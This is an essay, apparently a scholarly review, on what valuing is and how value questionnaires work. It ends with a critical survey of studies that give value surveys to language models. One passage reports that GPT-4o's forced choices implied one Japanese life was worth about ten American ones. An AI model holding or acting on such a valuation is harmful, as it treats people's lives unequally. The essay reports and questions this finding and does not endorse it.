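Martin and Lembo claim there is no evidence of a mismatch between interests and behaviour like the one between values and behaviour that troubles researchers. They call it curious but not paradoxical if a woman is not interested today in something that usually interests her. A defender of values could say the same about someone who is usually honest and tells a lie. Interests seem to escape the problem because Martin and Lembo expect less of them. A mismatch is also easy to imagine, as when a man sincerely says he is interested in opera but never goes to one or listens to a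 recording.

Explaining behavior by interests can be circular too. Martin and Lembo define interest partly by attention, so a researcher could infer from a boy's reading about dinosaurs that he is interested in them, and then explain the reading by the interest. Researchers can avoid this by measuring the interest separately. Martin and Lembo cite research in which students who said they found a text interesting spent longer on it than students who said it bored them. This evidence is useful, but it has the same form as evidence from a value questionnaire, in which people report something about themselves and researchers compare the report with what those people do.

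Interests do explain concrete attachments better than values do. A mother's concern for her child is a more natural explanation of why she runs into a burning house than her commitment to family security. Interests are less helpful when people care about strangers or about situations that do not exist yet. Ruth, for example, can apply her belief in equality to part-time workers she has never met. Martin and Lembo could say that she has an interest in equality, since they allow the object of an interest to be purely notional. But an interest in equality that guides her judgement of new cases is very similar to what Rokeach called a value.

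They also exclude interests in being or becoming something, such as wealthy or healthy, because they doubt that people experience interests in this way. This would rule out much of what people say they care about, including a timid man's wish to be brave. Nearly all of Rokeach's instrumental values concern what sort of person to be.

Finally, interests do not show whether people approve of what they care about. The lifelong gambler thinks about gambling constantly, notices every betting shop and feels each loss personally, so he has a strong interest in gambling by every part of the definition. That interest cannot explain why he wishes he could stop. Martin and Lembo could add a conflicting interest, perhaps in his family, but this would not explain why he is ashamed of one interest and proud of the other.

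## Philosophical accounts of valuing

A gambler who is ashamed of his gambling wants to gamble but does not value it. Philosophers disagree about what would have to change in his mind for him to value it. Part of the difficulty is that valuing seems to involve both motivation and judgment. Someone who values honesty usually has some motive to be honest and also judges that honesty is worth something. A desire could easily explain the motive and a belief could easily explain the judgment, so it isn't obvious that a single state of mind could explain both.

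### Can a judgement of worth move anyone?

The problem has a standard form in a symposium by Smith, Lewis and Johnston (1989), *Dispositional Theories of Value*. In his part of it, the philosopher Michael Smith lists three claims that each look true:

1. A person who judges an act to be right expresses a belief.
2. Anyone who makes such a judgement has some motive to do the act.
3. Every motive includes a desire.

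Together they imply that a certain kind of belief always brings a desire with it. But someone could presumably have the belief without the desire. Rokeach met the same difficulty when he defined a value as a belief.

Philippa Foot rejected the second claim. A man can know that etiquette requires a third-person reply to a letter written in the third person, and not care at all. Foot asked why morality should be different. Smith concedes that her challenge makes it necessary to distinguish recognising a norm from embracing it.

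Michael Stocker points out that people who are exhausted or in despair can see all the good they could do and have no will to do it. Smith answers with a weaker claim, that anyone who judges an act desirable either has some motive to do it or is irrational. This limits the link between judgment and motive to rational people, which makes it more plausible but less useful to psychologists, who study people whether or not they are rational.

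A bolder proposal is that a rational person's desire for something matches her confidence that it is good. *Desire Beyond Belief*, by Alan Hájek and Philip Pettit, describes how David Lewis formalized this proposal in order to refute it. The proposal is that V(A) = P(G), where V(A) is how strongly a person desires A, on a scale from 0 to 1, and P(G) is her confidence that A is good.

In the decision theory Lewis used, V(A) is the average value of the ways A could come true, weighted by how likely each is if A is true. Since those likelihoods are already conditional on A, learning that A is true doesn't change V(A). P(G) must then stay the same too, so P(G | A) = P(G), whatever else the person believes.

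The equation P(G | A) = P(G) cannot always hold. Suppose she treats A and G as independent and gives each a probability of 1/2. The four combinations (both true, only A, only G, neither) then have a probability of 1/4 each. If a reliable friend tells her that at least one is true, three combinations remain, each with a probability of 1/3. P(G) has risen to 2/3, but P(G | A) is still 1/2, so the equation fails.

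Hájek and Pettit think the proposal can avoid the proof if what counts as good depends partly on the person's state of mind, because "A is good" could then mean something different after she has talked to her friend. The proof rules out the simplest way of treating one state as both a belief and a desire, but it doesn't rule out the more modest idea that a rational person has some desire for whatever she believes to be good.

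Three cases help in comparing the more complex accounts of valuing. Joe is addicted to heroin and wants it badly, but he rejects that desire. Leo thinks opera is good but does not care for it. Mina, at four in the morning after a month of bad nights, feels nothing for her baby son. Most people would say that Joe does not value heroin, that Leo thinks opera is valuable but does not value it himself, and that Mina still values her son.

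### Wanting to want

In *Dispositional theories of value*, Lewis (1999) starts from the rough idea that values are what we are disposed to value. He defines valuing as desiring to desire, rather than simply desiring, because of cases like addiction. An addict who wants heroin but doesn't want to want it does not value it. The account also explains why valuing tends to move people, since a desire to desire is still a desire, and someone who fulfills it ends up wanting the thing itself.

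Lewis's account gives the right result for Mina as long as she still wants to care for her son, which tired parents usually do. Leo's case is less clear. If he is content not to care for opera, he does not value it. But if he wishes he liked it, perhaps because his friends do, Lewis's account implies that he already values it. It seems more accurate to say that he wishes he valued it.

A person can also want a desire out of curiosity. In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) borrows Harry Frankfurt's example of a man who wants to crave heroin so that he can know what addiction is like. The man needn't think heroin is worth having. Lewis could reply that he wants the craving only as a means to knowledge, and that valuing requires wanting a desire for its own sake.

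Watson's main objection is harder to answer. He raised it against Frankfurt, who had used second-order desires to explain free will, but it also applies to Lewis. A desire about a desire is only one more desire, and a person may not care whether it is satisfied. Suppose a man who was brought up to think dancing sinful wants to dance and also wants not to want to, but regards this second desire as a leftover from childhood. Lewis's account implies that he does not value dancing, even though he thinks dancing is splendid. Asking which second-order desires he wants to have only raises the same question about a third-order desire.

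Other people's intuitions may not match second-order desires either. *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters* (Knobe, 2024) compares an addict who rejects her craving with a reversed case in which a person rejects a good desire. Knobe studies which desires people assign to someone's "true self", not valuing as such, but the comparison suggests that observers who infer what others "really" value may be relying on their own view of what is good.

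Lewis also used his account of valuing to define what is valuable. He proposed that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. Pigden's *Desiring to Desire* traces the idea to a paper that Bertrand Russell read to a private society in Cambridge in 1897. G. E. Moore attacked it in 1903, arguing that people can sensibly ask whether what they desire to desire is good, which they could not do if "good" meant "what we desire to desire".

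Pigden thinks that Moore's argument would rule out correct definitions that are not obvious, but that a weaker version of it succeeds. He argues that the extinction of humanity could conceivably be good from the point of view of the universe, even though ideal human beings would not desire to desire it. Being good therefore seems to differ from being what we would ideally desire to desire. If Pigden is right, Lewis's definition of value is doubtful, but his description of the attitude of valuing could still be correct, and psychologists need only the description.

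### Judging good

Watson held in 1975 that to value something is to think it good. People can want what they do not think good at all. His examples are a mother with a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet. The player sees no merit at all in the injury. Velleman, in *The Guise of the Good*, makes fun of philosophers who overlook such cases, and calls an agent who acts intentionally only when he sees something desirable in the act "a square".

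Watson distinguishes valuing from desiring by the source of the want, not its object. Two people may both want to eat, one because he is hungry and the other because she thinks she ought to be better nourished. The two sources can also work together. People value good dinners partly because they get hungry, and would think it a loss if tasteless capsules abolished hunger.

Watson identifies a person's values with the principles and ends that person would set out, "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", as defining a good and defensible life. During a craving, Joe may sincerely say that a dose would be worth it, then take this back the next morning. Because Watson requires a cool moment, he takes the morning's judgement to reflect Joe's values.

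He also excludes attitudes that people have only absorbed. A woman brought up to think that divorce is always wrong may feel guilty at the thought of leaving her husband and call divorce wicked, although she sees no justification for staying. A questionnaire could easily record her attitude as a value because of her guilt and moral language, but he does not count it as one because it conflicts with her own judgement.

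The account fits Mina, who still thinks her son matters, but not Leo. He judges opera good, so the account implies that he values it, yet he does not. Watson claimed that to think a thing good is at the same time to desire it, and that if someone is never inclined to act on a supposed value, that counts against his holding it. But nothing suggests that Leo is insincere. He can explain what is good about *Don Giovanni* and still choose to spend the evening at the cinema.

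Watson later accepted the point, writing in *Free Action and Free Will* (1987) that his earlier view was too rationalistic because people can fail to value what they judge valuable. He added that, conversely, a person may throw himself into something thrilling that he does not think best and be wholly behind what he is doing.

In his 1992 paper *Valuing: Desiring or Believing?*, Smith defended a narrower version, on which to value an act is to believe that we would want to do it if we were fully rational. This belief is about acts, so Leo can think opera is good without believing he has any reason to buy a ticket. The account also explains why valuing should motivate people. Someone who believes she would want to do something if she were fully rational, but doesn't want to do it, is irrational by her own standards.

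This account works only if reason can criticise the things people want for their own sake. Smith explained how it can in his book *The Moral Problem*, but in *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024) he calls that explanation wrong and looks for a better one in the nature of agency. Leo could also still agree that a fully rational version of himself would go to the opera, and not care.

### A policy about reasons

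In essays from around 2000, Michael Bratman, known for his work on intentions and plans, describes valuing something as having a policy of giving it weight as a reason when one deliberates. He argues that judgements of worth often do not settle how a person will live. A woman may think that a life in politics and a life in music would both be good, and choose music. From then on, she considers whether each job or flat would leave her time and space to practise. Her opinion of politics has not changed, but she now values music in a way that she does not value politics.

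A policy shapes a person's plans over many years and keeps them consistent, which gives it a claim to represent her that a passing second-order wish lacks. Policies also account for all three cases. Joe's policy is to give his craving no weight, and Leo's is to give opera no weight when he plans his evenings. Mina's policy is to treat her son's hunger as a reason whatever she feels, so she gets up and warms the bottle.

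However, people can have a policy of treating something as a reason without valuing it. A civil servant might spend thirty years treating the wishes of a dozen ministers as reasons while thinking most of those wishes foolish. Bratman could require that she adopt the policy for its own sake and not for a salary, but then whether she values something would depend largely on why she adopted the policy. The account also seems too demanding for small children, since a four-year-old can treasure a rabbit without having any policies.

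### A cluster of attitudes

Each of these accounts picks one state and meets a case where that state occurs without valuing. Elizabeth Anderson, in her 1993 book *Value in Ethics and Economics*, and Samuel Scheffler, in his essay *Valuing*, conclude that valuing is not a single state. In Scheffler's version, a person who values something

- believes that it is good or worthwhile;
- is open to a range of emotions about it, such as fear when it is in danger and grief when it is lost;
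- tends to feel that these emotions are appropriate;
- tends to see facts about it as reasons for acting.

Leo has only the belief. Joe has strong feelings about heroin but doesn't think it deserves them. Mina feels nothing at four in the morning, but she is still capable of feeling. If her son stopped breathing, she would be terrified and would not think her terror excessive.

Anderson adds that people value different things in different ways. They love a child, respect a rival, admire a painting and use a spanner, and each attitude has its own standards. Someone who only used his friends would misunderstand friendship, however highly he rated their usefulness. A scale of importance from 0 to 7 does not capture these differences.

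Cluster accounts have difficulty with people who have most of the attitudes but lack one. A man might believe, as his parents did, that football is a waste of time, yet arrange his weekends around it, be miserable when his team loses, and think that anyone would be. By Scheffler's conditions he does not value football, because he doesn't believe that it is worthwhile. Many people would say that he values it a great deal and is mistaken about himself. Without the belief condition, he would count as valuing football, but the gambler might also count as valuing gambling on a day when he was not ashamed.

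| Does the person value it? | Common opinion | Wanting to want | Judging good | Policy | Cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe and heroin | No | No | No | No | No |
| Leo and opera | No | No, unless he wishes he liked it | Yes (Watson in 1975); not necessarily (Smith) | No | No |
| Mina and her son | Yes | Yes, if she still wants to care | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### What a questionnaire asks about

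Rokeach and Schwartz both asked people how important each value is as a guiding principle in their lives. This wording best fits the policy account, because something guides a person if she considers it when she decides. Using a questionnaire also relies on Watson's assumption that people can state their principles accurately in a calm moment, though Watson himself called it "something of a fiction" that most people have articulate conceptions of the good.

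If respondents take the word "guiding" seriously, the request should sort the three cases correctly. Joe would give pleasure a low mark, and Mina would give her family a high one, even after a bad night. But Leo can easily go wrong by recording only a judgement of worth. When he rates "a world of beauty", he may think of how fine beautiful things are and mark it as very important, though it has never affected his decisions.

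Schwartz's portraits, which respondents rate by how much they resemble the person described, also measure desires that the respondent rejects. Joe might truthfully say he is very much like a man who takes every chance of pleasure. The phrase "it is important to him" does not exclude Joe, because heroin is important to him in the sense that he organizes his day around it.

Also asking "Would you rather be less like this person?" would separate many of these cases. Joe and the gambler would say yes, while most people who see themselves in a portrait of someone kind would say no. The question borrows Lewis's idea, which is a useful check even if it fails as a definition.

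### Does a cluster answer the charge of incoherence?

Whether the cluster account supports the criticism that "value" covers several different things depends on how the attitudes in the cluster are related. For example, nobody needs a word for people who are left-handed and were born on a Tuesday, because the two traits are unrelated. But a fever, a cough and aching limbs belong together in influenza because they have a common cause.

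The attitudes in Scheffler's list are connected because some support others, not because they have a single cause. Mina's belief that her son matters gives her a reason to fear for him. Her fear makes her notice the loose stair-gate, and because she thinks the fear is appropriate, she treats the gate as something to fix. If she stopped believing that he mattered, the rest would make no sense to her. A concept that names such a structure is coherent, so on Scheffler's account the charge of incoherence fails, at least against the definition.

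Accepting this account means conceding two points to the critics. Rokeach's claim that a value is a belief describes at best one part of valuing, and for some people, like the football supporter, the question "does he value it?" has no definite answer. Eric Schwitzgebel accepts that attitudes in general can be indefinite in this way. In *Desiring, Valuing, and Believing Good* (2012), he argues that to value one thing over another is to live in a particular way, with characteristic patterns of behaviour, experience and thought. If visiting aliens showed the right pattern towards gold and molybdenum, we could say that they valued gold more without knowing anything about what went on inside them.

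Schwitzgebel thinks that almost the same pattern amounts to believing that gold is more valuable. Leo is a difficult case for this claim because he has the belief without most of the pattern. Schwitzgebel could answer that Leo only half believes opera is so good, because someone who really thought so would sometimes go.

Jahn and Beck (2023), in *Do you believe in Deep Down?*, contrast representationalist and dispositionalist conceptions of valuing. Roughly, a representationalist thinks that people store their values in some form that helps to produce their behaviour, while a dispositionalist like Schwitzgebel thinks that valuing something is just a pattern in how a person lives. The difference affects what a questionnaire could be measuring. A respondent might be able to look up a stored value, but if there is only a pattern, she has to summarise how she lives, as she would if asked whether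 she was a tidy person, and her friends might do it better.

Psychologists could test whether these attitudes go together by measuring, separately for each value, what people judge worthwhile, which emotions they feel over a month and which considerations they mention when making decisions. Strong agreement among the three measures would justify treating valuing as a single state with several components. If the agreement were weak, a single score for "honesty" would average over different states. The usual surveys cannot test this because they ask for only one answer per value.

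### Many values and no common measure

The accounts so far concern what it is to value one thing, but ranking values also requires people to compare them. *Value pluralism* is the view that there are several basic values, such as liberty, justice and happiness, which do not reduce to a single one. Isaiah Berlin, its best-known defender, thought that some of these values conflict so deeply that no life or society can have them all. Monists hold that there is only one basic value. For hedonists, that value is pleasure, and everything else matters only for the pleasure it brings.

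Psychologists can list ten or thirty-six values that people hold without committing themselves to pluralism, the view that more than one thing is good in itself. A hedonist, who thinks only pleasure is good in itself, could accept Schwartz's list and agree that most people value tradition for its own sake.

Having many values does not by itself make comparison impossible. A dog show judge weighs coat against gait and still names a winner. Values can also be ranked without a common unit. The stronger claim is that some pairs of options are *incomparable*, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Its main support is the *small-improvement argument*, which Ronald de Sousa and Joseph Raz put forward in the 1970s and 1980s.

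Suppose Dev can become a geologist or a primary-school teacher, and either job pays £40,000 a year. He has tried both and thought about them for months.

1. He judges that geology is not better than teaching, and that teaching is not better than geology.
2. Geology at £41,000 is better than geology at £40,000, since nothing else about the job changes.
3. Geology at £41,000 is still not better than teaching. The extra £1,000 does not settle his choice.
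4. If geology at £40,000 and teaching were exactly equal, anything better than one would be better than the other, so the extra £1,000 would settle it.
5. They are therefore not equal. Neither is better, and they are not equally good.

A true tie is different because a small improvement to either option breaks it. If someone offers Dev a choice between two identical envelopes with £100 in each, adding a penny to one gives him a reason to take that one.

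Ignorance could explain Dev's case. One career may be better for him, or the two may be exactly equal, and he cannot tell which because he doesn't know how his life would go. This is plausible for careers, but the same pattern appears where there is little to be ignorant of. In Ruth Chang's example, someone who has just tasted a cup of coffee and a cup of tea prefers neither, and still has no preference when the coffee is made slightly more fragrant. She does not seem to be missing any fact about how the drinks taste to her.

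### Parity or vagueness

Chang accepts that none of the three usual relations holds in such cases, but denies that the options are incomparable. In her 2002 paper *The Possibility of Parity*, she argues for a fourth relation, being *on a par*. In Dev's case, her argument starts with a terrible teaching job, in a violent school at half the pay. Geology is clearly better, so the two are comparable. The teaching job is then improved in tiny steps, such as slightly more money or slightly smaller classes, until it is the job Dev has on offer. Chang thinks that no such step could make a comparable pair incomparable. The final pair must then be comparable too, and since neither job is better and they are not equal, they must be related in some fourth way.

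Chang's argument has the same form as a well-known bad argument, which says that because losing one hair never makes a man bald, no man ever becomes bald. Chang thinks her principle is more secure than the one about hairs, but it will not persuade anyone who thinks small steps might add up to a difference in kind.

John Broome argues in *Is Incommensurability Vagueness?* (1997) that "better than" is vague, just as "bald" is. Suppose Dev's standards don't fix the exact salary at which geology would be as good as teaching, but place it somewhere between £35,000 and £45,000. At £46,000, geology is definitely better. At £40,000 and at £41,000, it is neither true nor false that geology is better, so the small rise doesn't settle which job is better. On this view, no fourth relation is needed, and Dev's only mistake was to say flatly in the first step that neither job is better.

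Chang replies that people can settle vague cases by fiat. A man who is borderline bald can tick either box when a form asks whether he is bald, and nothing important has gone wrong. But if Dev chose between two lives at random, he would feel that he had skipped a real question. That is true of many hard choices, though it may only show that the stakes are high, since a borderline case of "dead" would also matter a great deal.

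### What a complete ranking adds

A survey that requires a complete ranking assumes that, for every pair of values, one ranks above the other. If Chang or Broome is right, some respondents have no such order for at least some pairs, but must still give one. Allowing ties would not fix this, because a tie means that the two values are equal, and the small-improvement argument is meant to show that they are not.

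The argument concerns options, such as jobs, rather than values in the abstract, so it does not rule out ranking family above social recognition. It does undermine the idea of an exact rate of exchange between them. Some pairs of values may have a clear order while others have none. Watson thinks that a free agent must rank states of affairs by their worth, but he also allows that her standpoint may contain conflicts she cannot resolve and matters on which she does not know what to say.

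Rankings of values could look fairly stable on retest even if two thirds of each ranking were an artefact of the form. Suppose that people have a firm order for their top three and bottom three values on one of Rokeach's lists, but no order for the twelve in between, which they rank at random each time. For those twelve, the squared differences between the two occasions add up to 12 × (12² − 1)/6, or 286, on average. Rho for the whole list would then average 1 − 6 × 286/5,814, or about .70, which is at the lower end of the stability that Rokeach reported for his final lists.

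This is only a possibility. Carelessness would also lower rho, and people who have no order may still give the same arbitrary one each time. Researchers could learn more by presenting values in pairs and offering four answers: the first matters more, the second matters more, they matter equally, and "I can't put them in order". Someone who often chose the fourth answer would have a partial order, with some values above others and some pairs left open. Researchers can compare two people's partial orders by looking only at the pairs both have ranked, though this is less convenient than having a full set of ranks from 1 to 18 for each person.

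## Value measures and value definitions in work on AI systems

Researchers now routinely give value surveys to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These surveys work only if an answer means the same thing from a model as it does from a person. Developers also use the word "value" when they write down how a model should behave, and they need a definition clear enough to use in training.

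Giving a questionnaire to a model also tests the questionnaire. A model has learned from text how people talk about power, kindness or tradition, but it was not raised by parents and does not grow old. If its answers show a pattern also found in people's answers, the meanings of the words alone may be enough to produce that pattern.

### The World Values Survey for 106 models

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Do LLMs Have Values?* that LLMs do have values. They asked 106 models 242 questions from the World Values Survey, which interviews people in many countries about family, religion, politics and work. They compared the models' answers with those of about 95,000 people interviewed between 2017 and 2022.

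To score the answers on Schwartz's ten values, they first labelled each question with the values it was supposed to express. They then converted each answer to a number from 0 to 1. For the question of how important friends are in the respondent's life, "very important" scores 1, "rather important" 0.66, "not very important" 0.33 and "not at all important" 0. The score for each value is the average over the questions labelled with it.

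Models often change their answers when the wording changes, so the researchers put each question in 625 contexts. The contexts covered every combination of five levels of economic pressure, social norms, danger to the community and rank in a hierarchy (5⁴ = 625). The results therefore show each model as a cloud of points rather than a single profile.

The paper's query totals seem inconsistent. Asking 242 questions in 625 contexts takes 151,250 queries, which matches the stated figure of about 150,000 per model. At that rate, 106 models would require 15.9 million queries, but the methods section gives 31.8 million, twice as many. The researchers may have counted a second round in which models reasoned before answering, since they compare the two conditions elsewhere, but they do not explain the difference. The discrepancy probably does not affect the main result, but it leaves unclear which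 answers went into the averages.

The main result is that most models lie far from the average person. The average distance between people was .527. The twelve "closed" models in the paper's main table, most of which companies offer only as a service, had a mean distance of .984 from the human average. The ten smaller "open" models, which anyone can download, had a mean distance of .752. The closed models' profiles also resembled one another. Nine of the twelve were closest to the rarest of five human types, a group high in stimulation, power and self-direction that makes up about a tenth of the respondents.

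Zhang and colleagues describe the models as outside the range of human values, but their figures support this for only some of them. Two small models from the Hunyuan family were .505 and .410 from the human average, which is closer than people are to one another. The rarest human type includes a tenth of humanity, and its centre is .691 from the average. Six of the 22 models, including both versions of Claude, are closer to the average than that, so they can hardly be outside the human range.

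The comparison with countries has a different problem, which is that a model resembles one respondent more than it resembles a nation. The largest distance between two national populations was .484, and most models were farther than that from every country. On the measure used here, the distance between a country and a person who always gives the same answers is roughly that person's typical distance from the country's inhabitants. Since people differ from one another by .527 on average, many ordinary people would also be farther than .484 from every country. A single person's answers would also vary less than a nation's, as most models' did. This does not explain the whole gap, because the difference in averages accounted for about 92 per cent of the models' squared distance, and for a typical person the share would be nearer half.

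### Who decided what the questions measure

Five language models, not people, labeled the 242 questions by majority vote, and at least four of the five were also among the models being measured. For the question about friends, all five chose stimulation and conformity. Zhang and colleagues present this agreement as a sign of high confidence, but the obvious label seems to be benevolence, which concerns people one is close to. Under the chosen labels, a model that calls friends very important gets a higher score for stimulation, the value of seeking excitement.

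A unanimous vote by these models is less reassuring because they learned from much the same text and may share mistakes. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, show how systematic such mistakes can be. They gave 20 models 1,000 short Russian texts, a hundred for each of Schwartz's values, and asked which value each text expressed. The models ranked the correct value first 68 per cent of the time and in their top three 89 per cent of the time.

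Many of the errors were asymmetric. The models labelled 29.5 per cent of the universalism texts as benevolence, but only 2.9 per cent of the benevolence texts as universalism. For example, they would classify a demand for equal access to hospitals as a text about kindness. They also tended to label tradition texts as conformity and security texts as power.

These texts were easier than most, because Chetvergov and colleagues kept only those on which two other models agreed. The two models agreed on only a third of the 43,165 texts they both labelled. People also seem to find the task hard, since two human annotators chose the same value for 62 per cent of the final texts. A survey question that touches on several values may have no single right label, so researchers who map a survey to Schwartz's ten values should at least repeat the mapping with human labels.

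Stimulation is the most doubtful of the ten scores, and most of the closed models scored highest on it. In a later test on two small models, almost every reported change in stimulation was a multiple of an eighth, and the changes in power went up in steps of about a sixth. Averages over dozens of questions would change in much smaller steps, so each score is probably based on only a handful of questions. If the question about friends is one of them, it could noticeably shift the result.

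Even the human types are hard to interpret. The largest type, the "Curious Idealist", is high in stimulation and self-direction according to the paper's text, but its top values in the table are power, universalism and conformity. Another type, a quarter of respondents, scores low on everything. The researchers did not centre the scores, so that type may consist partly of people who seldom choose the strongest answer.

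A more basic objection is that a stable pattern of answers is not in itself a motive. Zhang and colleagues define a model's values as the "latent and stable preference structure" in its judgements, so most of what they need to find is consistency. Part of their evidence comes from a task in which models guessed the emoji that belonged to a tweet, and two models often repeated the same wrong guess. Repeating an error need not reflect a value, just as someone who always misspells "accommodate" does not necessarily value the wrong spelling.

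The answers were also not very stable. In the test on two small models, a prompt alone shifted more than half of the value scores by as much as countries typically differ. One prompt raised a model's score for power from .44 to .85. This weakens the claim that the survey had found a core of values that resists correction. It does not prove that the model has no values of its own, since a person can also play a part when asked.

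### Other formats, other values

If the survey scores measured something in the models, a different method should find roughly the same values. Lee (2026), in *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems*, made eight models choose between pairs of Schwartz's values in medicine, law, defence and four other fields. Four models chose universalism most often, and the other four chose security. Hedonism or power came last in every model.

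This is very different from the survey result. In the survey, GPT-5's top values were stimulation, hedonism and universalism. In the forced choices, the smaller GPT-5 Nano chose security in 97 per cent of the pairs that included it and hedonism in only 9 per cent. DeepSeek's models show a similar contrast. The two studies mostly used different versions of the models, which may explain some of the difference, but hedonism ranked second in the survey and last in the forced choices, a larger gap than one would expect from two measures of the same thing.

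A weakness of Lee's method is that each model wrote the dilemmas it then resolved. A model asked to set power against universalism may invent a minister who wants to silence a newspaper, which makes the choice easy. A human author might instead have written about a relief agency that needs authority over other agencies to get food through in time. The choices therefore partly measure how a model imagines each value, and different models did not face the same dilemmas. Lee also heads the organisation that runs the benchmark, and the organisation does not publish the scenarios or the scoring method.

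The consistency checks are more informative. When Lee repeated identical prompts after three or four weeks, the models made the same choice 92 to 99 per cent of the time. But across five different stories for the same pair of values under the same conditions, all five choices agreed in only 57 to 69 per cent of cases. Five coin tosses would all agree in 6 per cent of cases. A model that had a usual choice in each case, and changed it for one story in ten, would show about the same agreement as the models did.

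Lee also reports that at least three of the five choices agreed in every case, and treats this as confirmation that the models have genuine preferences. But five choices between two options always include at least three that are the same, even when they are made at random, so this result confirms nothing about preferences.

The forced choices also varied by field. In defence, Grok 4.1 Fast chose power in 66 per cent of its pairs, compared with 43 per cent overall, and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose it in 12 per cent, compared with 5 per cent overall. These shifts are not evidence against the models having values, since a person who dislikes giving orders may still think an army needs them.

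In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) used a *Q-sort*, in which respondents arrange statements in columns from least to most important, with a fixed number of places in each column. Thirty-five people and 12 models sorted the same 140 moral statements, with only eight places each in the top and bottom columns. The people's sorts fell into three broad viewpoints, which the researchers named empathic protection, civic decency, and liberty and accountability. Each model sorted the statements ten times at each of two randomness settings.

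The models' orderings matched people's only weakly. The researchers compared each model's average order with the human viewpoint it most resembled, and the median correlation was .14 (the highest was .33). A model's consistency did not indicate how closely it matched people. Two Qwen models produced exactly the same order every time, but a program that always returned the statements in the order it received them would also do this.

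Zheng and colleagues put more weight on a second comparison, between a "map" of the statements for people and one for each model, and these maps also matched poorly. But the human map came from differences between people's viewpoints, while each model's map came from differences between repeated runs of that model. There is no particular reason to expect random variation in one respondent's answers to resemble the disagreements in a population. The method also cannot score a model that answers identically every time, even if it reproduces a human viewpoint exactly, because there is no variation to map.

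The study's most worrying result may be how much GPT-5.1's ordering of the statements changed when the researchers rephrased the instructions. Its average order under the new wording correlated only .10 with the original at one setting and .30 at the other. The researchers ran each wording only three times, so these figures are rough, but people who sorted the same statements twice would probably produce much more similar orders.

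Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell had warned about such instability in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), which tested common ways of judging which culture a model's values resemble. The answers changed greatly when the researchers presented the questions differently. How closely a model matched a culture on some issues poorly predicted how closely it matched on others, and telling a model to answer as a member of a culture had erratic effects. An evaluator who tried only one format could therefore report a cultural leaning that would disappear in another.

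Researchers studying values in AI systems also face the old question of whether to use ranking or rating. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) had several models judge how strongly texts supported or opposed a value, on a scale from −10 to 10. When the models rated texts directly, they disagreed in 48 per cent of cases about whether a text was for or against the value. When each model instead compared texts with one another and the researchers calculated scores from the comparisons, disagreement fell to 29 per cent. The comparisons also agreed better with human labels. These results favour ranking for judging other people's texts, but do not show which format better captures a respondent's own values.

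### Utility functions fitted to choices

Another approach avoids lists of values altogether. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave models many pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a sum of money or saving a number of lives, and asked which they preferred. They then looked for a set of numbers, or *utilities*, that would account for the choices. In their model each outcome has an average utility μ and some random variation σ, and the probability of choosing outcome x over outcome y is

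P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ turns the standardised difference into a probability. If the two averages are equal, the probability is one half, and as the gap grows it approaches certainty.

The fit was better for larger models, which rarely had preferences that ran in a circle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. They also tended to treat a gamble as worth the average of its possible results, weighted by probability. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent value systems emerge as models grow. Some of the fitted values were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American ones.

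Coherent choices are weaker evidence of values than they seem. A program that always chose the outcome whose description came first in the alphabet would choose consistently, and a utility function would fit its choices perfectly. The results about gambles are harder to produce with such a simple rule, and the researchers also found that larger models more often favoured high-utility outcomes in open-ended questions. But a utility function describes what an agent chooses, not why. Ana and the swindler may both choose an honest supplier over a dishonest one, but the swindler does so because honest people are easier to cheat.

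The value the model placed on lives also depended on the question format. When Khan and her co-authors asked this kind of question again but allowed the model to answer that the two options were equal, it mostly did so. The forced choice had turned small, perhaps accidental leanings into an apparent ranking of nations, much as ranking all of Rokeach's values creates an order among values a person has never compared.

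### From answers to conduct

In *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) assigned values to seven models. A typical instruction was to imagine being a person who greatly values power, with a short definition added. The models then answered Schwartz's portrait questionnaire and several questionnaires about behaviour, such as which charities they would support.

The simulated people's answers formed Schwartz's circle. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the human map, the best method scored between .77 and .88, depending on the model. This method mixed answers given under the ten value instructions with answers given without one, because about half of people have no dominant value. The links between values and reported behaviour also resembled those in human studies, with an average correlation of .59.

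This success complicates the debate about Schwartz's theory. He attributes the circle to conflicts that arise when people act on their values, but these models only had to work out which descriptions suit a person who loves power. Chetvergov and colleagues similarly found that half of the models' labelling errors were neighbouring values, twice as many as expected by chance. Real conflicts may still produce the circle in people, but the meanings of the words seem to be enough to produce it.

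The behaviour in this study also consisted of questionnaire answers. Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) went further in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*. They trained models to give one value a low rating while keeping their ratings of the other nine, then showed them posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one example, a woman who has just got out of debt refuses to lend a struggling friend a large sum. A model trained to give security a low rating should be more likely to blame her.

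On average, judgements moved in the expected direction in all three models, but the effects ranged from large to none. Training against security moved one model's judgements by 61 per cent on the researchers' scale and another's by 11 per cent. Training against conformity lowered conformity ratings on new survey questions but moved judgements slightly the wrong way in every model. GPT-4o had labelled each quarrel with the value it involved, though two people who checked a sample mostly found the labels reasonable.

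This is a cleaner experiment than researchers can run on people, because Nie and colleagues could change the ratings of one value directly and give control models the same training with unchanged ratings. The results suggest that survey answers and moral judgements sometimes depend on the same thing inside a model. But judging a stranger's quarrel is quite different from acting. The researchers also tested models in a text-based game that rewards ambition, where training against achievement had the clearest effect and training against power had mixed effects.

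In *Values in the Wild* (2025), Huang, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic looked for values in what the company's model, Claude, had already told its users. They started with 700,000 anonymised conversations from a week in February 2025 and kept about 308,000 in which the user wanted more than facts. They counted any normative consideration that seemed to shape Claude's reply as a value. Claude itself extracted 3,307 values from the conversations. The most common included helpfulness, professionalism and transparency.

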